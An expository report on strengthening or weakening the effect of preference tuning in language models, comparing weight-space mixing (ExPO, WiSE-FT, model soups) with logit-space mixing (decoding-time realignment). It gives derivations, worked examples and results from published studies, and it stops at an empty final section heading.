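# Extrapolating alignment fine-tuning in weight space and in logit space

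## Checkpoints, weights, logits and policies

Developers usually pretrain a large language model on a large body of text, then apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers, and then preference tuning, in which the model learns from judgements about which of several answers is better. Each later stage starts from the weights (the model's adjustable numbers) that the previous one produced. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights. Anyone who has the checkpoints from just before and just after preference tuning can strengthen or weaken the effect of that tuning without further training, either by moving the weights along the straight line through the two checkpoints or by running both models and mixing their output scores at every step of generation. The two methods have almost the same formula but usually produce different models.

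### A developer with two checkpoints

Hugging Face published both the SFT checkpoint and the aligned (preference-tuned) checkpoint of its open chat model Zephyr-7b. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reports scores for both on six public benchmarks. Preference tuning raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common human falsehoods, from 43.58 to 57.45. It also lowered the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 36.47 to 12.74. The average over all six benchmarks hardly changed (59.78 before, 59.23 after).

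A developer building an arithmetic tutor would want less of this tuning's effect, and one worried about falsehoods might want more. Either could retrain at a different strength, but each strength needs its own run. According to *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), preference-tuning a model of this size commonly takes four or eight 80 GB data-centre GPUs.

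Developers of open models fairly often release both the SFT and the preference-tuned checkpoints, but far from always. Zheng and colleagues could not test Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma or Qwen because the developers had released the final checkpoints without the SFT ones. *Olmo 3* (2025), by contrast, describes a release that includes the checkpoints from every stage. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists SFT and preference-tuned pairs that anyone could download this autumn, among them Olmo models from 1 to 32 billion parameters, Tülu 3 and Zephyr. Several of these families go through a further stage after preference tuning, so isolating what preference tuning did requires the checkpoint saved right after it, which may not be the last one released.

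### From weights to the probability of a response

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which the context is "So long and thanks for" and the model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". To generate text, a program samples one token from this distribution, appends it to the context, and runs the model again on the longer context.

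The model uses its weights, written θ, to compute those probabilities. The textbook's next chapter, *Transformers*, describes the computation. The model looks up a vector for each token of the context and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (12 in a small model, 96 in the largest GPT-3). In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, and then a small feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Before each of these two steps, a normalisation step rescales the vectors. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a list of scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits, written h.

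A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the whole list into probabilities that sum to one:

p(i) = exp(h_i) / Σ_j exp(h_j)

Adding the same constant to every logit does not change the probabilities, because the constant cancels. Only the differences between logits matter, and the difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose the vocabulary holds only "Sure" and "Sorry", and a user makes a dubious request. The SFT model gives the two tokens logits of 2 and 0, so it begins with "Sure" 88% of the time. The aligned model gives them logits of 0 and 1, so it begins with "Sorry" 73% of the time.

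The step from weights to logits is longer and harder to analyse than the step from logits to probabilities. Attention multiplies quantities that depend on the weights and passes the result through its own softmax, normalisation divides by a standard deviation, and every layer works on the output of the one below, so doubling a change in the weights does not generally double the change in the logits.

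Token probabilities multiply into the probability of a whole response. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y1, y2 and so on up to yn,

π(y|x) = π(y1|x) · π(y2|x, y1) · … · π(yn|x, y1, …, yn−1)

In the textbook example, "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all", so the continuation "all the" has a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. The function π is the model's policy, a term from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines a policy as a probability distribution over possible completions. Weights and logits affect users only through the policy.

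The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so small differences per token compound quickly. If the aligned model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability 1% higher (in relative terms) than the SFT model does, the whole response becomes about seven times as likely. A convenient measure of this difference is the log-ratio, log π1(y|x) − log π0(y|x), where π0 is the policy of the SFT checkpoint and π1 that of the aligned one. The log-ratio of a response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens.

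### What preference tuning does to the policy

SFT trains the model to give high probability to answers that people wrote as demonstrations. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 13,000 prompts for this stage of training InstructGPT, an early and influential example.

Preference tuning comes in two main forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labellers rank several responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains a reward model to predict the rankings. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the SFT model to maximize the reward model's score minus a penalty for moving away from the SFT policy.

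Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, does without both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. It takes pairs of a preferred and a rejected response and minimises the average of

−log σ(β · (R_w − R_l))

where σ is the logistic function, R_w is the log-ratio of the preferred response and R_l that of the rejected one, with the model in training in the place of π1. Training therefore pushes up the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and pushes hardest on the pairs that the model currently has in the wrong order.

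The penalty in RLHF uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution P lies from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

With the aligned policy as P and the SFT policy as Q, this is the average log-ratio over responses that the aligned model itself generates. For the "Sure" and "Sorry" models it comes to about 1.01. With the roles reversed it is 0.83, so the KL divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

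average reward − β · KL(π‖π0)

and β, the KL strength, sets how much a departure from the SFT policy costs. DPO contains the same β and, as Rafailov and colleagues show, implicitly optimises the same objective. (The best possible policy under this objective has a closed form, and it is what links β to the mixing of logits.)

Training penalises departure from the starting policy because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and a policy that drifts far enough can produce responses that score well but read badly. Even with this penalty, Ouyang and colleagues found that their tuned models did worse than the original GPT-3 on reading comprehension, commonsense completion and French-to-English translation. They called this an "alignment tax", and Zephyr's drop in arithmetic looks like another instance of it.

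With unlimited computing power, a developer who wants a different tradeoff would choose another β and train again. Weight mixing and logit mixing are attempts to get a similar result from the two existing checkpoints.

### The two operations

Let θ0 and h0 be the weights and logits of the SFT checkpoint, and θ1 and h1 those of the aligned checkpoint. The mixing coefficient λ is a single number that gives the position on the line through the two checkpoints.

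Weight mixing: θ(λ) = θ0 + λ(θ1 − θ0)

Logit mixing: h(λ) = h0 + λ(h1 − h0)

A developer mixes the weights once, before generating anything. The subtraction and addition apply to every weight in the network, and the result is one ordinary model that computes its own logits.

Logit mixing combines the outputs of two models at every token, without creating a new set of model weights. Both models process the same prompt and the text generated so far. The program then combines their two lists of logits, applies the softmax to the result, samples a token, and appends it to the context for both models.

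Choosing λ between 0 and 1 is interpolation, and choosing λ above 1 is extrapolation. Each formula is also a weighted sum, (1 − λ) times the SFT quantity plus λ times the aligned one. Extrapolation therefore gives the SFT checkpoint a negative coefficient. At λ = 2, for example, the mixed logits are 2h1 − h0. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, mixing logits at λ = 0.5 gives "Sure" a logit of 1 and "Sorry" a logit of 0.5, so "Sorry" has a 38% chance. At λ = 2 the logits are −2 and 2, and the chance of "Sorry" rises to 98%.

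To compare the operations, write f(θ) for the logits that a network with weights θ computes in some fixed context. Then h0 = f(θ0) and h1 = f(θ1), and the two methods sample from the softmax of, respectively,

f(θ0 + λ(θ1 − θ0))  and  f(θ0) + λ(f(θ1) − f(θ0))

At λ = 0 both expressions reduce to f(θ0), and at λ = 1 both reduce to f(θ1), so the two methods agree at the checkpoints. They need not agree at other values of λ.

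Weight mixing and logit mixing can give different logits even in a network with only two weights. Suppose the weights are a and b, and the network produces one logit, the product ab. If both weights are 1 in the SFT checkpoint and 2 in the aligned one, the logit goes from 1 to 4. Weight mixing then gives (1 + λ)², and logit mixing gives 1 + 3λ. The difference is λ(λ − 1), which is zero only at λ = 0 and λ = 1.

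| λ | Logit from weight mixing | Logit from logit mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | 36 | 16 |

Between the checkpoints the methods nearly agree, and beyond the aligned one they separate fast. (That weight mixing overshoots here is an accident of the example; with other weights it could just as well fall short.)

The literature uses several letters for λ. ExPO, the weight-extrapolation method of Zheng and colleagues, measures its step from the aligned checkpoint instead of the SFT one:

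θ2 = θ1 + α(θ1 − θ0) = θ0 + (1 + α)(θ1 − θ0)

Hence λ = 1 + α. They tried α from 0.1 to 0.5 on released models, which corresponds to λ from 1.1 to 1.5. For logit mixing, Liu and colleagues use λ in the same sense as this report and tested it at 2, 5 and 10. Values of λ in weight space and in logit space are not directly comparable, because an equal λ marks an equal fraction of the way along two different lines. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) writes β for this report's λ, and that β is unrelated to the KL strength.

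### Straight lines and better behaviour

Three claims about a change to a model are easy to confuse: that the change is linear in the weights, that it is linear in the logits, and that it improves the model.

Weight mixing is linear in the weights by definition. Whether further training would have moved the weights along the same line is an empirical question. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* studies this question for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where the reward comes from a check such as whether a maths answer is correct. It uses extrapolation to predict the weights at a later point in the same training run.

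Logit mixing is likewise linear in the logits by definition. Weight mixing is linear in the logits only if f is linear along the line between the checkpoints, which depends on the network, the two checkpoints and the context.

Neither kind of linearity determines whether the model gets better. In the RLVR work, the forecast models all lay on the same straight line. They improved on AIME24, a set of competition maths problems, when the step was moderate, but the gain shrank as the step grew. Logit mixing on Zephyr followed a similar pattern in one example from Liu and colleagues, who asked the model how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at λ = 0 and firmly refused at λ = 1. At λ = 10 it still refused, but words began to run together and the text was losing coherence.

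Whether a change in the weights counts as an improvement also depends on what is measured. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) applies weight mixing to code models trained with reinforcement learning, and finds that changing the mixing coefficient trades correctness against efficiency. Interpolation moved the model along this trade-off between the trained checkpoints, and extrapolation continued it past them. A step that improves correctness can therefore be a loss to a user who cares about efficiency. The trade-off held over a narrower range for a 7-billion-parameter model than for a 32-billion-parameter one, and on one side of that range the smaller model's output failed mostly through formatting errors.

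## Mixing logits as a change of regularisation strength

Unlike weight mixing, logit mixing has a derivation that explains what λ means. Liu and colleagues, who call the method decoding-time realignment (DeRa), showed that under ideal conditions, mixing the SFT and aligned policies with coefficient λ gives the policy that preference tuning would have produced at KL strength β/λ instead of β. Setting λ = 2 would therefore give the model trained at half the KL strength, and λ = 0.5 the model trained at twice the strength, without any retraining. No real language model meets the ideal conditions exactly, so the case for the method rests largely on comparisons with retrained models.

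### From a reward to a geometric mixture

Fix a prompt and leave it out of the notation. Written out in full, the objective of preference tuning is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π0(y) )

where r(y) is the reward of response y and the sums run over all possible responses. To get the best policy, multiply the SFT probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β) and rescale so that the results sum to one:

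π1(y) = π0(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,  where Z = Σ π0(y) exp(r(y)/β)

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) gives a short proof. Taking logarithms and rearranging,

r(y) = β log( π1(y) / π0(y) ) + β log Z

Putting this in place of r(y) in J makes π0 cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π1)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so J has its unique maximum at π = π1.

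In the rearranged equation, the reward divided by β equals the log-ratio plus a constant that is the same for every response to a given prompt. Anyone who has both policies can therefore work out how much the training favoured one response over another without seeing the reward model.

Now suppose that the developer had trained at strength β/λ. The best policy would be proportional to π0(y) exp(λ r(y)/β), and exp(r(y)/β) is just Z π1(y)/π0(y). The factor Z^λ is the same for every response and disappears in the rescaling, so

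π_λ(y) = π0(y)^(1−λ) π1(y)^λ / C

where C makes the probabilities sum to one. This is a geometric mixture of the two policies: it averages their log-probabilities, with weights 1 − λ and λ, where an ordinary mixture would average the probabilities. The reward no longer appears. At λ = 0 the formula gives the SFT policy, which corresponds to an infinitely strong penalty, and at λ = 1 the aligned one. Nothing in the algebra stops at λ = 1, and the formula is as exact for extrapolation as for interpolation. (Multiplying the reward and β by the same number leaves the optimum where it was, so one can equally read λ = 2 as doubling the reward and keeping the penalty.)

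Zephyr's developers trained it with β = 0.1. Mixing at λ = 2 would then stand in for a Zephyr trained with β = 0.05, and mixing at λ = 0.5 for one trained with β = 0.2.

### One token at a time

The trouble is C, a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of different 200-token responses has about 940 digits. DeRa sidesteps this by applying the same formula to the next token only:

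p_λ(i) = p0(i)^(1−λ) p1(i)^λ / C_t

Here p0 and p1 are the two models' next-token probabilities given the text so far. C_t is a sum over the vocabulary, and any program that runs both models can compute it.

This rule is exactly logit mixing. By the definition of the softmax, log p0(i) is h0(i) minus a constant that is the same for all tokens, and likewise for log p1(i). The logarithm of p0(i)^(1−λ) p1(i)^λ is therefore (1 − λ) h0(i) + λ h1(i) minus a constant. Subtracting a constant from every logit doesn't change the softmax, so p_λ is the softmax of h0 + λ(h1 − h0). If a response were a single token, the whole chain of reasoning would be exact. In the "Sure" and "Sorry" example, ideal tuning at half the KL strength would then give "Sorry" the same 98% chance as mixing at λ = 2.

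The shortcut is slightly older than DeRa. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses a mixture of the same kind, also computed one step at a time, as the opponent that a model plays against during training.

We can conclude that logit mixing imitates retraining only if we assume that the aligned checkpoint is the optimum of J, that a network of its kind can represent the optimum, and that normalising at each token instead of over whole responses does little harm.

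### Whether training reaches the optimum

Fine-tuning often does not reach the optimum. Rafailov and colleagues did 22 training runs on a sentiment task, using several methods and regularisation strengths, and compared reward with KL divergence from the starting model. The optima for different β form a single curve, which gives the highest reward attainable at each divergence. DPO did strictly better than PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF), so PPO cannot have been on that curve.

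DPO also falls short. The closed form lets us calculate how often an ideally tuned model would give the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) finds that many of the leading models of the time were 19 to 59 percentage points below that rate. DPO rarely corrected pairs that the starting model ranked wrongly.

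DPO's optimum may also differ from the RLHF optimum for the same β. The DPO loss on a pair keeps falling as the margin between the two log-ratios grows. If each pair appears once in the data, with one winner, nothing in the loss on that pair stops the margin at the value β implies. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) proves a related result that DPO and RLHF share an optimum only under a certain condition, and that where the condition fails, a policy with wider margins than the RLHF optimum has a lower DPO loss.

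The algebra still holds, because any aligned checkpoint, however badly trained, is the exact optimum of J for some reward, namely β times its own log-ratio. Substituting that reward into the formula for π1 gives Z = 1. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* also notes that the checkpoint does not necessarily maximise the reward its developers intended. So the geometric mixture is the policy that tuning at β/λ would produce for the reward this checkpoint appears to have learned. Retraining uses the original reward or data again, and may go wrong in different ways. Mixing at λ = 2 doubles every log-ratio, up to the rescaling, including those the training got wrong.

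### Whether a network can represent the optimum

The optimum of J is the best of all probability distributions, but training searches only those that some setting of the weights can produce. To generate text from the optimum token by token, a network must in effect compute how much reward follows each possible next token, which can be much harder than what the SFT model computes. According to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a family of networks cannot be assumed to contain any of the reward-weighted policies except the starting model itself. For some ordinary language models and simple pass-or-fail checks on their output, no model that generates token by token can match the distribution of the responses that pass.

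When the network cannot match the optimum π1 exactly, the policy it learns depends on the training method. Maximising J, as RLHF does, means minimising KL(π‖π1), while *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) shows that DPO corresponds to minimising KL(π1‖π). The two objectives have the same minimum if the network can match π1, but generally not otherwise. The RLHF direction penalises responses that are unlikely under π1, and the DPO direction penalises leaving out responses that are likely under π1. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) adds that, when the network cannot match π1, the outcome of DPO depends on how often each pair occurs in the preference data, and the average reward can even fall below that of the starting model.

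A model retrained at β/λ can only approximate the ideal policy, because it is restricted to what one network can represent. The logit mixture uses two networks, so it does not have that restriction. If the mixture and the retrained model disagree, the retrained model may be the one further from the ideal policy.

### Normalising at each token

A small example shows what goes wrong when C_t replaces C. Suppose the SFT model begins a response with A or B, each with probability 0.5. After A it continues with "good" or "bad", again with probability 0.5 each, and after B there is only one continuation. The factor exp(r/β) is 3 for A-good and 1 for the other two responses.

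The SFT probabilities of A-good, A-bad and B are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. Multiplying by the factors gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, which sum to 1.5, so the ideal aligned policy has probabilities of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. It begins with A two thirds of the time, and after A it generates "good" three quarters of the time.

Setting λ = 2 squares the factors, giving weights of 2.25, 0.25 and 0.5, which sum to 3. The exact mixture therefore begins with A with probability 2.5/3, or 0.833. Token-wise mixing uses only the first token's probabilities, which give A a weight of (2/3)²/0.5 = 8/9 and B a weight of (1/3)²/0.5 = 2/9, so A gets probability 0.8. After A, both methods give "good" a probability of 0.9, because the per-token formula is exact when no further tokens follow.

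| λ | Chance of A, exact mixture | Chance of A, token-wise mixing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.577 | 0.586 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.833 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.992 | 0.970 |

The exact and token-wise mixtures separate quickly as λ grows, which is easier to see in odds than in probabilities. At λ = 2, the odds of A against B are 5 to 1 in the exact mixture and 4 to 1 in the token-wise one. At λ = 10, they are 29,525 to 1 and 1,024 to 1.

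The discrepancy has a simple form. In the exact mixture, the weight of a next token a is its token-wise weight, π0(a)^(1−λ) π1(a)^λ, multiplied by

W(a) = Σ π0(z|a)^(1−λ) π1(z|a)^λ

where the sum runs over every continuation z that could follow a. Token-wise mixing leaves W out. In the example W is 1.25 after A and 1 after B, which accounts for the difference between odds of 4 and 5. When λ is above 1, W is at least 1, and it grows with the difference between the two models' continuations. Logit extrapolation therefore gives too little weight to tokens after which the tuning changed a lot, at least relative to tokens after which it changed little. Between 0 and 1 the error runs the other way and is usually smaller. If W were the same for every token there would be no error at all.

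In the special case where every SFT logit is zero, logit mixing multiplies the aligned logits by λ, which is ordinary sampling at a temperature of 1/λ. The whole-response counterpart, for responses of a fixed length, raises the probability of each complete response to the power λ and rescales once. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) proves that the two methods generally differ, because the normalising constant at each step depends on the text so far. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) explains that whole-response sharpening favours tokens that lead to a few highly probable continuations, whereas low-temperature sampling favours tokens that lead to many improbable ones. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) concludes that matching the exact next-token probabilities of whole-response sharpening appears to require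 information about what follows each candidate token, which the current logits do not contain.

In *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-2 two prompts, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and looked for completions that were probable under both. They generated 200 completions and scored each twice, once by multiplying the two sets of next-token probabilities and normalising at every step, and once by multiplying the probabilities of the complete strings. The token-wise score gave relatively too much probability to "a great guy" and too little to "Carl Sagan". As a check, they also scored the completions under the prompt "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation with these scores was 0.958 for the whole-string scores and 0.090 for the token-wise scores.

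That large gap comes from a toy case with an old model, and the gain from closing it seems modest on practical tasks. Chan and colleagues closed part of it with sequential Monte Carlo, which generates several responses in parallel (ten in most of their experiments) and weights each one to correct for the step-by-step normalisation. When they combined two prompts for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, token-wise mixing sorted 26.2% of word lists correctly, the same as the better prompt alone. The corrected mixture sorted 28.5% correctly, but the confidence intervals overlap.

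The same correction would work for DeRa. It would involve sampling some responses by logit mixing, multiplying the values of C_t along each one, and choosing among the responses with probability proportional to these products. In the example above, C_t after A is 1.25, and this extra weight turns 0.8 into 0.833. But Chan and colleagues mixed prompts and unrelated models with positive weights, and did not test an SFT model and its aligned successor at λ above 1. The ratios can become much more extreme in that case, and a handful of samples may not be enough.

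### Tests against retrained models

Liu and colleagues tested all the assumptions at once by training models at several KL strengths and comparing each with the logit mixture meant to approximate it. Their main tests, from 2024, used T5 models with well under a billion parameters, far smaller than chat models then or now.

The simplest test used a hand-written reward. T5-small first learned to summarise news articles, then underwent PPO training at β = 0.1 with a reward of 0 for summaries of length between 40 and 50 and −1 for all others. As λ rose, the logit mixtures and the retrained models earned similar, increasing rewards, and their summaries had similar length distributions. The quality of the summaries fell in both cases, as expected, since a model can earn this reward by copying the article and cutting it off at the right point. It is encouraging that the mixtures reproduced this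 side effect, although such a simple reward is not a demanding test of the theory.

The harder test used TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts for summarising. A T5-Large model served as the policy and another, trained on human preferences, as the reward model. The base aligned model again had β = 0.1. Liu and colleagues set λ to 0.5, 2/3, 1, 2, 5 and 10, which corresponds to KL strengths from 0.2 down to 0.01, and generated summaries of 1,000 test posts at each setting. PaLM 2, a much larger model, then picked the better of two summaries, with the order shuffled. The win rates of the mixtures and the retrained models generally agreed, even above λ = 1, whether the opponent was the SFT model or the base aligned model. The mixtures indicated that β = 0.1 was too strong a penalty, and models retrained at lower strengths did beat the original. In a repeat with DPO, the mixtures indicated that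 the penalty should be stronger, and their win rates again tracked those of the retrained models.

Agreement in win rates is a fairly loose standard, since two policies can win equally often with quite different summaries. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared the models' probabilities using pairwise accuracy, the share of human-labelled pairs in which a model gives the preferred summary a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. The mixtures and the retrained models scored about the same for small λ, but the gap between them widened as λ grew. Liu and colleagues had expected this because λ above 1 is extrapolation, but that cannot be the whole explanation, since the whole-response formula is equally valid on both sides of 1. More likely, the errors in the premises grow with λ, because the mixture multiplies the checkpoint's errors and token-wise normalisation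 moves further from the exact answer.

Liu and colleagues ran one check on a larger model, mixing the logits of the two Zephyr-7b checkpoints at values of λ from 0 to 2 (they also tried mixing the weights). They scored the results on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions that GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The score was already close to its peak at λ = 0.5, which suggested that Zephyr could take a stronger penalty with little loss in score, so they retrained it at β = 0.2. The new model scored 7.23 on MT-Bench against 7.37 for the original, and 30.02 on GSM8K against 12.74, recovering most of the arithmetic ability that the original tuning had lost. This is a good demonstration of the procedure they recommend, which is to find a promising strength by mixing and then retrain only at that strength. However, it tests the theory at only one value of λ, which is in the interpolation range.

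Manujith, Teoh and colleagues (2026) later repeated the comparison in *DeRaDiff*, which adapts the method to diffusion models. These models make an image by removing noise in many small steps, so the mixing happens at each denoising step instead of at each token. The researchers aligned the image model SDXL at six KL strengths and used the version with β = 2000 (the scale differs from that of language models) to imitate the other five. The table gives average PickScores, a learned measure of how much people would like the image.

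| β of the retrained model | λ | Retrained | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 |
| 8000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 |
| 5000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 |
| 1000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 |

Manujith and colleagues report errors of at most 0.14% for λ up to 1, 0.78% at λ = 2 and 1.35% at λ = 4. These errors are small, but so are the differences between the retrained models. From β = 1000 to β = 10000 their scores span 0.0006, and the error at λ = 2 is three times that. A developer relying on the mixture would have concluded that halving the penalty from 2000 to 1000 makes the images worse, although retraining left the score practically unchanged. The mixture correctly showed that a penalty of 500 is too weak, but it overestimated the damage.

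For larger language models there is only indirect evidence. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) compared DPO models with logit mixtures at λ = 2. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, mixing raised the win rate from 26.2% to 36.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.5% to 58.0% for Qwen2.5 7B, but lowered it from 15.6% to 9.9% for Qwen2.5 1.5B. They did not retrain the models at β/2 for comparison. However, their DPO scores are identical to those in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, for which Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) tried several values of β and the learning rate and kept the best. If they tried half the winning β, then training at that strength did worse than the model they kept, whereas mixing at λ = 2 did better for the two larger models. In that case the gains came from something other than a faithful imitation of training at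 β/2.

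## Averaging the weights of related checkpoints

No rule like the β/λ rule exists for weight mixing. Support for weight mixing comes from experiments, the early ones mostly with image classifiers, in which researchers averaged the weights of two or more networks and found that the result worked well. Averaging would not work at all for most pairs of networks.

### Barriers on the line between two networks

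Consider a network with two hidden neurons, each of which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The first neuron receives x, the second receives −x, and the network adds their outputs, so it computes |x|. Swapping the two neurons gives a second network that also computes |x|. The incoming weights are 1 and −1 in the first network and −1 and 1 in the second, so each averages to 0, and a network with the averaged weights outputs 0 for every x.

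Layers in real networks contain hundreds or thousands of neurons, and two training runs from different random starting weights have no reason to put the same feature in the same place. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how badly averaging fails. For two trained networks with weights θa and θb, and with E(θ) for the error rate, the height of the barrier between them is

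B = max E((1 − λ)θa + λθb) − ½ (E(θa) + E(θb))

where the maximum runs over λ from 0 to 1. (Putting the loss in place of the error rate gives the loss barrier.) Two networks have linear mode connectivity if B is about zero. In practice Frankle and colleagues checked 30 evenly spaced values of λ and accepted a barrier below two percentage points.

Frankle and colleagues first trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random starting weights, changing only the order of the training images and the random distortions applied to them. Except in LeNet, a small network for recognising digits, the error midway between the two sets of trained weights rose to the level of random guessing, so a common starting point is not enough. They then trained a single network for a while before copying it and training the copies separately. The rise in error disappeared once the shared period lasted about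 3% of training for the small ResNet-20 and 20% for the larger ResNet-50. Giving the copies a full-length training run after the split produced the same results in two of the smaller networks, so the shared period did not help there merely by leaving the copies less time to drift apart.

Models fine-tuned from one pretrained network share far more than 20% of their training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) reports that such models stay in one basin, a connected region of low loss, and that averaging their weights does no harm. However, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that fine-tuning one pretrained language model on a text task can lead to any of a small set of basins, and that models in different basins may generalise differently. Rearranging neurons did not seem to bring those basins together.

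Rearranging neurons can help a great deal when networks were trained independently. According to *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), the first successes, in 2023, needed image networks 16 to 32 times wider than usual, and the first demonstration for transformers, in 2025, used a broader class of rearrangements. An SFT checkpoint and its aligned successor shouldn't need rearranging, because preference tuning starts with every neuron already in place.

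The formula for B does assume that the two networks are about equally good, which an SFT checkpoint and an aligned one often aren't on a given test. If their error rates are 10% and 30%, a perfectly straight line between the two gives B = 10 points, although no mixture is worse than the worse endpoint. For unequal endpoints a better standard is

accuracy of θ(λ) ≥ (1 − λ) · accuracy of θ0 + λ · accuracy of θ1

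Sending each question to θ1 with probability λ and otherwise to θ0 achieves the right-hand side without mixing weights. Weight mixing is worthwhile only when it does better than this random routing.

### Averaging a model with its own starting point

Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found that it did better in their main tests on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web. CLIP can classify images without training on the task (zero-shot) by comparing a picture with captions such as "a photo of a lemon" and choosing the closest. Fine-tuning on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, makes it more accurate on similar photographs and less accurate on sketches, paintings and other images that differ from them. Their remedy, WiSE-FT, has three steps:

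1. Build the zero-shot classifier from CLIP and the class captions, and call its weights θ0.
2. Fine-tune all the weights on the target data to get θ1.
3. Use the model with weights (1 − λ)θ0 + λθ1, with λ between 0 and 1, and λ = 0.5 if there is no reason to prefer another value.

The table gives the largest CLIP model's accuracies in per cent. The middle column is the average over five test sets that differ from ImageNet, and the last column is for one of those five.

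| Model | ImageNet | Five shifted test sets | Sketches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot (λ = 0) | 76.6 | 73.4 | 60.9 |
| Fine-tuned (λ = 1) | 86.2 | 68.6 | 57.9 |
| WiSE-FT (λ = 0.5) | 86.8 | 76.9 | 64.7 |

The mixture of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models beat both of them on ImageNet and on each of the five other datasets. A simpler case, in which Wortsman and colleagues trained only the last layer, partly explains why. The logits are then linear in the trained weights, so mixing the weights is the same as mixing the logits. The zero-shot model had a wider gap between its top two logits on most of the unusual images, and the fine-tuned model had a wider gap on the ordinary ones. When the two disagreed, the mixture therefore tended to give the answer of the model more likely to be right.

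Wortsman and colleagues also compared mixing with retraining using different settings. Two learning rates that gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart differed by as much as 8 points on the shifted sets, so a developer who looked only at ImageNet could easily have picked the wrong one. Changing λ after training gave trade-offs at least as good as those from changing the other settings, including the strength of a penalty on the distance from θ0. That penalty acts on the weights rather than the policy, but it serves a similar purpose to the KL penalty in preference tuning.

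*Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar result from a single run with one model. Mixing at λ = 0.5 raised one score on held-out data from 71.6 to 82.3, while the corresponding score on the target data went from 91.1 to 91.5.

### Model soups

WiSE-FT averages the weights of a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) instead averaged models fine-tuned separately from the same pretrained weights. Developers often train many such models with different settings, keep the best one and discard the rest. A uniform soup is the plain average of all of them. To make a greedy soup, developers start with the model that is most accurate on held-out data, then try adding the others in descending order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the average's held-out accuracy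 does not fall.

Among 72 fine-tuned versions of a smaller CLIP model, the best single model scored 80.38% on ImageNet. The uniform soup scored 79.97%, and the greedy soup, which kept only five models, scored 81.03%. Both soups beat the best single model on the shifted test sets, where the uniform soup scored 51.45%, the greedy soup 50.75% and the single model 47.83%. A greedy soup of 14 out of 58 versions of a much larger model, ViT-G, scored 90.94% on ImageNet, which beat the previous record by only 0.06 points.

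The uniform soup suffers when some of its ingredients are poor or lie across a barrier from the others, which happened mainly at high learning rates. So a shared pretrained ancestor does not guarantee connectivity if fine-tuning moves the weights far enough. The gains on text were also smaller. On four text-classification tasks with two older language models, BERT and T5, greedy soups improved on the best single model by between 0 and 0.8 points. (Rewarded soups, a later relative, average models tuned for different rewards.)

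### Recovering what RLHF lost

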